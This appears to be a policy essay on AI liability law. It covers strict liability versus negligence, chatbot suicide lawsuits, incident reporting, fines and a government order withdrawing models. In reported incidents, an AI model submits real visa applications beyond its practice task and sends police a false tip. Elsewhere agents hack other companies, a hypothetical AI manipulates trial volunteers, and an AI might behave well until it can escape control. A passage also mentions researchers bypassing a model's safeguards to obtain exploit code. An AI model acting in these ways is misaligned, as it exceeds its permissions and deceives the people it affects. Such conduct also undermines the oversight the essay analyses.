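Under the bill, victims could recover the full sum from any developer that contributed to the model, and the developers would then divide the cost among themselves. A developer could not argue in its defense that the model acted on its own, or use a contract to pass the cost to its customers. Businesses that only use a model, cloud providers, universities and ordinary users would owe nothing under the bill, though other laws would still apply to them.

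The thresholds leave out most of what has gone wrong so far. The Hugging Face hack did far less than $1 billion of damage, and a model that killed fewer than 100 people would remain under ordinary law. However, the count of deaths can cover everything a developer's models do over 12 months, so a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might reach 100 through separate suicides if the families could prove that it caused them. A bigger gap is that the bill doesn't require developers to carry insurance, even though it is aimed at disasters large enough to bankrupt them.

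### The defence of negligence

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks scholars have dismissed negligence too quickly. A main argument of *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) is that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm their models do, while they collect only part of the benefit.

Suppose a chatbot's answers about drug doses are worth $10 million a year to its users, earn the developer $1 million and lead to $2 million of harm despite every reasonable safeguard. Society is better off with the answers, but under strict liability the developer would lose $1 million a year by allowing them, so it would train the model to refuse. Under negligence it would owe nothing, because giving the answers was reasonable.

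Weil and Shavell would solve this by subsidising activities that benefit other people. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change which questions the model refuses, since the developer could take the money and still have it refuse risky ones. Only a subsidy for particular kinds of answer would help, and legislatures are unlikely to design one.

Supporters of strict liability can also limit it to especially dangerous abilities. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could define these, because a model that finds flaws in simple software differs only in degree from one that attacks a power grid on its own. If many such models are already available, releasing another may also help defenders more than attackers. The Future of Life Institute's bill avoids much of the definition problem because a court would mostly have to measure how much harm occurred, but the court would still not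 count the model's benefits.

Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree most sharply about whether negligence law can cover the decision to release a model. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil holds that courts examine how carefully a company does something, not whether it should do it. Some failures come from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent. If no precaution would have helped, Weil argues, a court has no grounds to find the company negligent.

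Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model despite a serious remaining danger can itself be careless. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In an older English case, in which a cricket ball hit a passer-by, a judge remarked that people shouldn't play cricket on a ground where they can't do so without substantial risk. Society accepts the ordinary risks of driving, so courts don't treat a car trip as careless in itself, but society has never accepted the release of AI systems that nobody can control. A developer that told a jury it had no way to prevent the danger would invite punitive damages. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had tried this defence. In the lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, for example, OpenAI says that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly and that the model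 passed.

Ramakrishnan shows that negligence law can cover the decision to release, but Weil may still be right about how often it will. A drug too harmful for anyone to take is an easy case. But most frontier models are useful to millions of people, and a jury would have to weigh those benefits against a danger that experts can't measure.

For now, judges are likely to follow Ramakrishnan's approach. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts probably won't impose strict liability on AI makers under existing law, at least if they consider AI socially useful. Victims would have to show that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Carelessness is hard to prove while the industry is still working out what good practice is, but Calo thinks negligence law can push companies towards better testing, as it did in computer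 security. Strict liability would probably need new legislation. A European product-liability directive that takes effect in December 2026 moves somewhat in that direction by making it easier to claim for harm from defective commercial AI software.

American judges could also make negligence easier to prove. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model plainly malfunctions, for instance by urging a user to commit suicide, the victim's family should be able to put the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The developer could still argue that it had been careful. He also wants courts to let people sue over carelessness that causes only financial loss or only emotional distress, which the law now seldom allows. Without that change, someone defrauded by a developer's sales agent might recover nothing from the developer.

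### Harm that the company cannot pay for

A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of damages can't deter it from risking harm beyond that amount. Lawyers call this the judgment-proof problem. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) uses two disasters to show the scale. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate. The richest developers might be able to pay for a disaster like Katrina, but none could pay for a pandemic.

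To illustrate the problem, Ramakrishnan describes a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One has a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The other is more profitable but has a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion of damage. The table assumes the developer is worth $800 billion.

| | 1% risk of $1 trillion | 1% risk of $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $10 billion | $50 billion |
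| Expected payment under strict liability | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Expected payment under negligence, if a court would fault only the more dangerous release | Nothing | $8 billion |

Under strict liability, either disaster would cost the developer everything it has, so it has no financial reason to choose the smaller one. Under negligence, choosing the less dangerous release might save the company, because a jury could find that it had been careful. If that choice were certain to save the company, the developer would take the more dangerous option only if it earned at least $8 billion more. If the safer choice improved its chance of winning in court by only 20 percentage points, that choice would still be worth $1.6 billion.

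This reasoning also affects who has influence inside a company. Under either strict liability or negligence, its lawyers can tell managers that better testing makes a disaster less likely. Under negligence, they can also say that testing may help the company in court afterwards and save it from bankruptcy.

Negligence doesn't always solve the problem, as another of Ramakrishnan's examples unintentionally shows. A developer with $5 billion in assets can choose among three levels of precaution against a $200 billion disaster. If the developer does nothing, the disaster has a 2% chance of happening.

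| Precautions | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected loss of assets | Total cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive precautions are the best for society, because they cost $150 million more than the advanced ones and prevent a further $800 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the company chooses the basic ones. Ramakrishnan says that negligence would give it a significant incentive to do better. It would if courts accepted the advanced precautions as reasonable care, since the company would then pay $50 million and owe nothing after a disaster. But if courts required the comprehensive ones, complying would cost $200 million, while taking basic precautions and risking bankruptcy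 would cost $60 million. The company would then choose the basic precautions, leaving everyone less safe than under the more lenient standard.

Developers are getting richer, which helps a little. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 valued the company at $1.5 trillion, above the limit in Ramakrishnan's first example. But most of that value consists of expected future profits, which would largely vanish if the company's model killed thousands of people. Ramakrishnan also warns that after a disaster, but before the court rules, a developer facing ruin might rush ahead with something even riskier in the hope of earning enough to survive.

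### Insurance, near misses and shared bills

Legislators could require developers to buy liability insurance before they release a model, just as drivers must insure their cars. Suppose an insurer covered the whole $200 billion in Ramakrishnan's example of the three precautions and charged a premium equal to the expected harm. The premium would be $2 billion with basic precautions, $1 billion with advanced ones and $200 million with comprehensive ones. The company would choose the comprehensive precautions because they would save it far more in premiums than they cost.

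The scheme depends on the insurer knowing how safe the company is. If it charged every company the same premium, a company could not lower its premium by taking precautions. Insurers set car premiums using millions of past claims, but they have no such record for AI disasters. Weil acknowledges that regulators and insurers would need better ways to test models before they could set the required cover or the premiums. Even with better tests, no insurer would cover a loss of trillions. The United States dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power by capping what plant operators owe. Weil rejects a cap for AI because it helps to organise compensation but does nothing to deter companies from risking the largest disasters.

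Weil's solution is to make companies pay before the disaster, when a smaller accident reveals the danger. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and, when it can't find enough volunteers honestly, manipulates people into joining. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries, and Weil would add punitive damages for the much larger catastrophe that a similar but more cunning system might have caused.

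Whether near-miss damages can cover the harm from a catastrophe depends on how many near misses happen for each catastrophe. If there are a thousand, the damages can account for harm up to a thousand times what a company and its insurer could pay at once. For a $16 trillion disaster, each near miss would cost the company responsible $16 billion. If there are only ten, each would have to cost $1.6 trillion, which would bankrupt the company. Near misses could be rare because, as Weil points out, an AI system that understood its situation might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control.

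A court would also have to set damages for a disaster that didn't happen. After the Hugging Face hack, one expert might testify that the same carelessness had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $16 trillion disaster, and another that the chance was one in 100. The damages would be $1.6 billion on the first estimate and $160 billion on the second. Another obstacle is that the US Supreme Court has ruled that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times compensatory damages, so an accident that did $10 million of damage would usually bring less than $100 million in punitive damages, however close it came to catastrophe.

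Friedman would make the rest of the industry pay whatever the responsible developer can't. Each company's share would depend on its level of risk, judged by factors such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue. American states already use a similar arrangement to pay policyholders when an insurance company fails. Friedman hopes developers would watch one another, share safety tools and agree on common standards, since each would lose money from another's disaster. The law could exempt these agreements from competition rules.

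A company might be careless if its competitors were going to pay for the damage it caused. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the responsible company spend all its own money first. He also suggests lower thresholds, so that competitors would start paying before that point, in case the company is too useful to lose, for example because it is close to a breakthrough in safety.

Other weaknesses are harder to fix. Computing power and revenue measure a developer's size rather than its caution, so a careful large company might pay more than a reckless small one. Even together, the companies might not be able to pay for the damage from a pandemic. Shared liability could even speed up a race. In Tan's model, each company compares releasing its AI with letting its rival go first, and having to pay for the rival's disaster would give it less reason to wait. The proposal therefore depends on companies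 being able to restrain one another, and a developer in another country might refuse to open its laboratories or to pay.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could also make directors personally liable after a catastrophe if their company had not hired independent experts to investigate its risks. The directors' savings wouldn't compensate many victims, but a director who cares little about the difference between $1 trillion and $5 trillion of harm may care a lot about losing a house. But he doubts that any change to liability would be enough. In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that detailed safety rules might be premature because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared, but by 2026 he considered such rules urgent.

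### What the chatbot lawsuits changed

The best evidence of how AI companies react to damages claims comes from lawsuits over chatbots and young people. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become intensely attached to one of its chatbots. As the case became public, the company announced messages that would direct users who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line. In December, days after two more families sued, it announced a separate model for teenagers. The following October, it said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

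OpenAI also moved quickly after Adam Raine's parents sued it in August 2025. About a month later it introduced parental controls for ChatGPT, including alerts to parents if a teenager seemed to be in acute distress. More lawsuits followed, including seven filed on one day that November.

The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered, but they weren't the only pressure. Journalists were reporting on the deaths, the Federal Trade Commission had begun its inquiry into companion chatbots, and both companies wanted to reassure parents, who are customers. Character.AI banned open-ended chats for minors about two weeks after California passed a law that lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. If the company was reacting to that law, the ban supports the case for liability, but outsiders can't tell how much each pressure contributed.

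The courts have decided little. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss Garcia's case and held that Character.AI's chatbot was a product, which allowed claims under product-liability law. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle that case and four others, so no jury decided whether they had been careless. In Raine's case, OpenAI denies that it was careless and disputes the cause of his death, alleging that he was already mentally ill.

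Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Futurism reported that investors had once valued the company at more than $1 billion. In December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Much of its value had gone elsewhere before any court could rule, when Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in 2024 to license its technology, hire its founders and buy out investors. A developer can therefore become judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes, without causing a catastrophe. People injured by the chatbots who have not yet settled may have to share what is left with the other creditors, while the service continues under a new owner.

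These cases are unusually well suited to damages because the victims are identifiable and their conversations with the chatbot are on record. They provide less evidence about harm to strangers. Newer lawsuits may provide better evidence. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI companies now also face claims over loss of control. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a push by senators from both parties to make the developers and users of advanced models criminally and civilly liable for misuse.

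### Open models and customers' markets

Developers of open models publish the weights, so anyone can download, modify and run them. The developer can't see who is using the model or withdraw it, and may earn nothing from it. The Future of Life Institute's bill would nevertheless make frontier developers pay for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that an open model, or someone else's modified version, caused within five years of the original model's release. A developer might well stop publishing weights. That would prevent some misuse, but it would also deprive independent researchers of models to study and leave more power with a few companies.

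Legal scholars have been reluctant to hold people liable for software they give away. According to Choi in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, a review of the scholarship found no article that favoured including open-source developers in a liability scheme. Choi finds this puzzling because flaws in such software have caused severe security problems and often go unrepaired for years.

Liability could also unintentionally favour open models. Ramakrishnan notes that after a cyberattack, victims may struggle to prove which open model the attacker used, whereas a company that runs its model on its own computers can keep records of use. The riskier kind of release may therefore be harder to sue over. Some foreign developers could also avoid paying, since a Chinese company that publishes a model worldwide but owns nothing in the United States could ignore an American judgment.

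Kahn reports a different objection, that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' markets. Suppose a developer earns $1 million a year by supplying a model to a company that makes software for running power stations, and the company earns $10 million from the software. If the expected cost of a disaster is $2 million a year and the developer bears all of it, the developer can expect to lose $1 million a year by supplying the model. It could raise its price, or it could sell the power-station software itself, which would let it control how customers use the model and keep the full $10 million. The model bill would strengthen this incentive by exempting the software company and forbidding contracts that share the cost. But its high thresholds would limit the effect to uses that could plausibly lead to a catastrophe, so a developer would have little reason to take over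 its customers' business in areas like translation or bookkeeping.

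## Can penalties make developers less careful or less open?

Penalties can make developers less careful or less open. A developer that fears lawsuits may avoid tests whose results could be used against it in court. It may also treat a fine as the price of breaking a rule, or produce documents instead of making its models safer. Penalties can also lead developers to hold back products that would do more good than harm. Such effects have occurred in other fields, but there is little evidence of how common they are among AI developers. Laws can reduce these effects by punishing companies that fail to test or that hide faults, and by reducing penalties for those that disclose them.

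### Test results as evidence

Ramakrishnan favours lawsuits for negligence but thinks they give companies a reason not to look for dangers in their own products. If a developer finds a fault and releases the model anyway, its records can help victims prove that the fault hurt them. The records can also show that managers knew about the danger, which exposes the company to punitive damages. Lawyers know this problem well from lawsuits over toxic chemicals.

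Suppose a test costs $500,000, and there is a 10% chance that the model has a fault, which the test would find. A model released with the fault has a 5% chance of doing $1 billion of harm. Fixing the fault would cost $20 million, mostly in lost time. If the developer never ran the test, victims would have a 20% chance of winning in court. If it ran the test and ignored the result, they would have an 80% chance, and the jury would add $500 million in punitive damages.

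| Developer's choice | Expected cost to the developer | Expected harm to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Don't test | $1 million | $5 million |
| Test, and repair any fault | $2.5 million | None |
| Test, but release the model anyway | $6.5 million | $5 million |

The public would want the developer to test, because spending $2.5 million on testing and repairs prevents $5 million of expected harm. But the developer saves $1.5 million by not testing. The test itself is cheap, but a bad result would force the developer to choose between an expensive repair and a much larger legal risk, and this deters it from testing.

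Abolishing liability would not make this model safer, because a developer that never paid for harm would have no financial reason to repair the fault. It might still run the test if its engineers could use the results. If the results were worth $700,000 to them, a developer with no liability would test the model and release it with the fault unrepaired, while one that faced lawsuits would still prefer not to test. The lawsuits would then make the model no more dangerous, but they would leave the fault undiscovered.

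The law could change the developer's choice by charging it for skipping the test. In this example, any expected penalty above $1.5 million would be enough. Courts could also treat skipping the test as carelessness, which would be enough if it gave victims of an untested model more than a 50% chance of winning. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case in which a court found that operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver breached the duty of care. Tugs commonly went without one, but a receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo. By the same logic, a developer could not excuse skipping a test because its competitors skip it too.

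Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would solve the problem, because victims would still have to prove that the model caused their injuries, and that proof might come from the company's own tests.

Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic about records. They cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry, which found that thoroughly documenting how a company manages risk can greatly reduce its liability. Both views can be right, because records in the example hurt only a developer that found the fault and ignored it. As Ramakrishnan accepts, a developer that repaired the fault could use its records to show that it had been careful.

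He also argues that the incentive not to test is stronger in AI than in other dangerous industries, where regulators require tests. This is less true in Europe than in the United States, because the EU's AI Act requires developers to assess serious risks. His argument rests on legal reasoning and the history of other products, so it can't be used to estimate how many tests AI companies have skipped. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish many unflattering test results, so legal risk is probably not all they consider when deciding what to disclose.

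### Late and partial incident reports

In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The company detected this only in late September, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). It told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police criticised the delay, but most of it came before Anthropic knew what had happened. Kahn reports that the company seems to have found the incident while reviewing old logs of its agents' activity. A company afraid of what its logs contained would probably not have reviewed them, so a simpler explanation for the delay than fear is that nobody was watching for this behaviour at the time.

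Still, a company that fears creating evidence against itself might also choose not to monitor its agents. The dates don't show whether a developer was unable to monitor them or preferred not to.

Anthropic also disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. Hoefer explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load, so it found the real one. Anthropic says in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that it left out the names of the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but without the names it is harder for journalists, or anyone who might sue, to check Anthropic's judgement that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact".

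OpenAI initially said nothing about the attack on Hugging Face because it didn't know about it until Hugging Face told the company. California claims that OpenAI admitted to far more losses of control than it had made public. If a court confirms this, fear of liability would be a more plausible explanation in that case, but companies also leave out incidents that are embarrassing or seem trivial. Ramakrishnan himself says that market pressure creates much of the incentive to avoid bad news, so removing the threat of lawsuits would not make developers fully open.

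### A fine as a price

The best-known evidence that a fine can increase the behaviour it punishes comes from day-care centres. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with any children whose parents were late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late parents. Six randomly chosen centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents at least ten minutes late, and dropped it 12 weeks later without explanation. The table gives averages calculated from the paper's data.

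| Period | Late pick-ups a week, six centres with the fine | Late pick-ups a week, four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| First month of the fine (weeks 5–8) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Whole period of the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups doubled and stayed high even after the fine ended. The contract didn't mention lateness, so before the fine parents may have worried that the centre would eventually do something drastic, such as expelling their child. Gneezy and Rustichini think the fine convinced parents that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues describe another explanation, that the fine turned the teacher's extra time into something parents could buy and so weakened their feeling that they ought to be punctual.

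The fine was small compared with a parking fine in Israel, which was 75 shekels at the time, or a babysitter's pay of 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Gneezy and Rustichini do not claim that every fine has this effect, and suggest that a very large one might have stopped lateness altogether.

In a French city, by contrast, lateness fell after the municipal day-care centres began fining parents for it. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, the city justified it by the burden that lateness put on staff, and repeated lateness could ultimately lead the city to exclude a child. Parents therefore had no reason to think that a small payment was the worst they faced. But the city introduced all these features together, so nobody can tell which of them mattered.

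The Haifa result is less likely with an AI company than with a parent, because the company's lawyers and finance staff already compare the cost of obeying a rule with the cost of breaking it. If a company decides only on that basis, adding a fine can't make a violation more attractive. The paper mills also reduced their violations after fines that averaged only $48,000. However, the mills already knew that regulators could fine them, whereas the day-care centres were introducing fines for the first time, as governments are now doing with AI.

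The effect could still work through the people inside a company. Suppose a safety team wants to delay a release because the company promised to finish certain tests first. Without a penalty, they would be arguing about whether to keep the promise. If the law sets a maximum penalty of $1 million, an executive can say that the company will just pay it. This would be a mistake if victims or a state could also sue for much larger sums, so legislators can reduce the danger by making clear that paying a civil penalty does not settle other claims.

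### Paperwork instead of safety

Rules about documents are easy to enforce, but a company can often satisfy them without making its products safer. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. It found that people followed the formal procedures but practised "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so serious safety problems persisted.

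SB 53 creates a similar risk in California. OpenAI could have avoided the complaint about its missing risk tiers by publishing a few more ratings, without changing any of its models. The law also penalises companies for breaking their own safety frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that stops testing after 20 days is much harder to sue if it promised "appropriate" testing than if it promised 30 days.

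Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The timing fits this worry, but the company gave several other reasons, so the timing is weak evidence that the law caused the change. The Fukushima example is also limited, because it concerns how an industry and its regulators managed risk and does not isolate the effect of penalties.

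Documents can improve safety if somebody checks them against the product. Kierans and colleagues give the example of DO-178C, an aviation software standard that requires developers to document their work from design to maintenance so that authorities can audit it. They argue that the standard has helped innovation by making companies less uncertain about their liability. Their case study doesn't measure that benefit, but the principle of checking documents carries over to AI. A regulator could repeat a sample of the tests in a developer's safety report and penalise the company if the results were very different.

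### Useful products and distant developers

Lawsuits nearly drove the vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough out of the American market. By the mid-1980s, families were filing more than 200 suits a year against its makers. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew, and the third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. In 1986 Congress created a fund that compensates people for vaccine injuries without requiring proof of fault.

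Vaccine makers were unusually vulnerable because they earned little from a product that also protected people who never bought it. Frontier developers earn tens of billions of dollars from their models, so they are unlikely to abandon the business. They could more easily make a model refuse useful but risky questions, like those about drug doses in Ramakrishnan's example. In race models, sanctions can also suppress useful innovation when the risk is low. Penalties for unsafe models are new, so there is little direct evidence of either effect in AI.

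Penalties can also favour large companies, because compliance costs don't shrink with a company's size. A $2 million yearly audit would take 0.004% of OpenAI's annual revenue, but 10% for a start-up earning $20 million a year. SB 53 avoids much of this problem by exempting smaller companies from its penalties, even if their models are dangerous.

Some companies have delayed or withheld products in places with strict rules. Meta launched its social network Threads in the EU in December 2023, five months after the American launch. In 2024 it said it would withhold some new AI models from Europe because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. These decisions were mainly about rules on data and competition, and Meta did not move its laboratories in response. Moving them would not have helped much, since EU rules apply to anyone who sells there.

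Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $50 billion, a fifth of it from Europe, and keeps 20% as profit. Leaving Europe would cost it $2 billion a year, more than the maximum fine of $1.5 billion. Launching a new model there a month late would cost at most about $170 million. Penalties of this size are therefore more likely to delay European launches than to drive developers away.

Open models are a more serious way round the law, because criminals anywhere can download one from a developer that American and European courts can't reach. Kahn reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from such models. OpenAI competes with them, so he has an interest in giving this warning. Penalties that slowed only the developers those courts can reach might move some misuse to other developers' models without preventing it. But no penalty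 under an AI safety law has yet been large enough to show whether this would happen.

### Making it cheaper to report than to hide

Suppose a developer discovers that one of its agents has broken into another company's computers. If it reports the break-in, it pays R. If it keeps quiet, there is a chance q that somebody finds out, in which case it pays the ordinary penalty F plus an extra penalty C for concealment. A company that cares only about money will report if

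R < q·(F + C)

The table assumes an ordinary penalty of $50 million.

| Rule | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Same penalty either way, 10% chance of discovery | $50 million | $5 million |
| 95% discount for reporting, 10% chance of discovery | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| 50% discount, extra $250 million for concealment, 10% chance of discovery | $25 million | $30 million |
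| 50% discount, no extra penalty, 60% chance of discovery | $25 million | $30 million |

Under every rule except the first, the company can expect to pay less by reporting a break-in than by hiding it, but the rules differ in how much reason they give it to prevent one. With the 95% discount, a break-in costs the company only $2.5 million, half of what it could expect to pay by hiding it under the first rule, so it has less reason to be careful. With the smaller discount and the extra penalty for concealment, the cost rises to $25 million. Large discounts encourage reporting but weaken deterrence, while penalties for concealment can improve both.

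Heavy penalties for concealment, however, might make a developer monitor its agents less, because a company can't conceal what it doesn't know. Lawsuits can discourage testing for the same reason. The law would therefore also have to require developers to monitor their agents and keep logs.

Aviation has the best-known system of leniency for people who report their own mistakes. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after a misunderstanding, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding, but pilots had no national system for sharing such warnings. Since 1976 they have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension.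 The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and a pilot with another violation in the previous five years loses it.

The scheme has collected well over a million reports, so leniency evidently persuades people to come forward. The number of crashes the reports prevented is harder to estimate, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same years. The rules would need to change to work for AI. A frontier developer with several incidents a year would use up a protection like the pilots' almost immediately. Reports would also be hard to make anonymous, because there are so few companies that the details of an incident could easily identify the developer.

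Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, draw on reporting systems in other fields and favour a mix of mandatory and voluntary reporting. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would legally require reporting, but only for incidents that happen after a model is in use. That rule would not cover the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a test.

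Some AI developers already have a private way to share safety information. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement under which companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities in frontier models. This lets a company warn its competitors without publishing evidence against itself, but outsiders can't tell how much the companies share.

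### The White House's disclosure demand

On October 9, 2026, the day Anthropic published its report, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm (full statement in Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). It said that this was "not optional", but named no penalty for companies that stayed silent. Kahn calls the order the closest the administration had come to requiring anything of AI developers, and notes that the administration had long implied that uncooperative companies might face limits on their releases.

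About a week later, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on handling such incidents. Hoefer explains that it covers any case in which an agent, without instructions, does something significant that undermines the limits its operator has set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. It also covers near misses. This is much broader than the definition in SB 53. The agencies ask companies to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter and to investigate the causes of each incident. Hoefer warns that a candid report could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to engineers trying to prevent the next failure.

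The administration also soon began to worry that liability could make companies less open. In October it was still relying on the threat of liability, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks considered more effective than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). On November 12 the task force urged agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months. An unnamed official said the old standards might have a "chilling effect" on the sharing of information (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*).

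Accounts differ on whose reports the task force wanted. Eastland describes an incentive for AI companies to report, while EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters, describes efforts to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. The difference matters because protecting a bank that reports an attack does not weaken a developer's reasons to be careful. Protecting the developer might weaken them, unless the protection is limited to incidents that the developer reports promptly and did not cause through recklessness.

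Federal leniency is also a limited incentive, because it doesn't bind the states or private victims. California sued OpenAI four days after the meeting. A developer deciding whether to report an incident to Washington would have to consider whether its report could be used as evidence in state court.

### Whistleblowers and auditors

Employees can make concealment riskier. SB 53 protects those who report certain dangers, but protection from dismissal may not be enough for someone who expects reporting to end their career in the industry. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in large cases. A similar reward under SB 53 would be at most $300,000 for a single violation, which may be less than a senior AI researcher earns in a year. Higher penalties would allow larger rewards.

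Outside auditors can find problems that no employee reports. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have each agreed to hire one by December 31, 2026. The promise is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors, who reported that only 7% of factories exceeded a limit on airborne particles. Independent checks found that 59% did. In a randomised experiment, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues gave some factories randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and spot-checked by other inspectors. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and these factories polluted less. The regulator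 could already punish factories that broke the limits, so the experiment shows how honest audits can strengthen existing penalties but doesn't test whether audits would work without them.

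## Could release controls, rewards or self-regulation work without fines?

Governments can stop an unsafe release without fining anyone. In June 2026, for example, a government letter took Anthropic's two best models off the market within hours. Rewards and self-regulation have a weaker record, and the versions that work best usually rely on the threat of a penalty, such as a lawsuit that companies can avoid by getting certified or a plant closure ordered by a regulator. Alternatives that need such a threat only partly replace financial sanctions.

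### The order to withdraw Fable and Mythos

On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the department's letter did not give details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

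*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The department probably sent an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a company to get a licence, without public consultation. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. David Sacks said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Anthropic said that every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If so, withdrawing Fable would do little to keep such code from criminals, but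 Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result.

The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to let officials test its most advanced models before release and to tell them quickly about serious ways to bypass its safeguards. The order therefore changed Anthropic's conduct in less than three weeks, whereas Italy's privacy fine on OpenAI took three years and ended without a payment.

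### Voluntary tests that companies hesitate to refuse

Ten days before the order, President Trump had set up a voluntary system for testing new models. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that a developer can give the government up to 30 days with a model before sharing it with trusted partners. The public usually gets the model after the partners do. Officials use classified tests to decide which models the system covers, and the president's order bars anyone from turning the system into compulsory licensing.

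OpenAI was the next company to release a major model. On June 26, at the government's request, it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of launching it openly as planned. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want this to become "the long-term default". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI cooperated because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, also calls the system involuntary in practice, although the two think tanks are on opposite sides of American politics. OpenAI may also have wanted to protect its government contracts. Either way, it delayed a valuable product even though it faced no legal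 fine for releasing on time.

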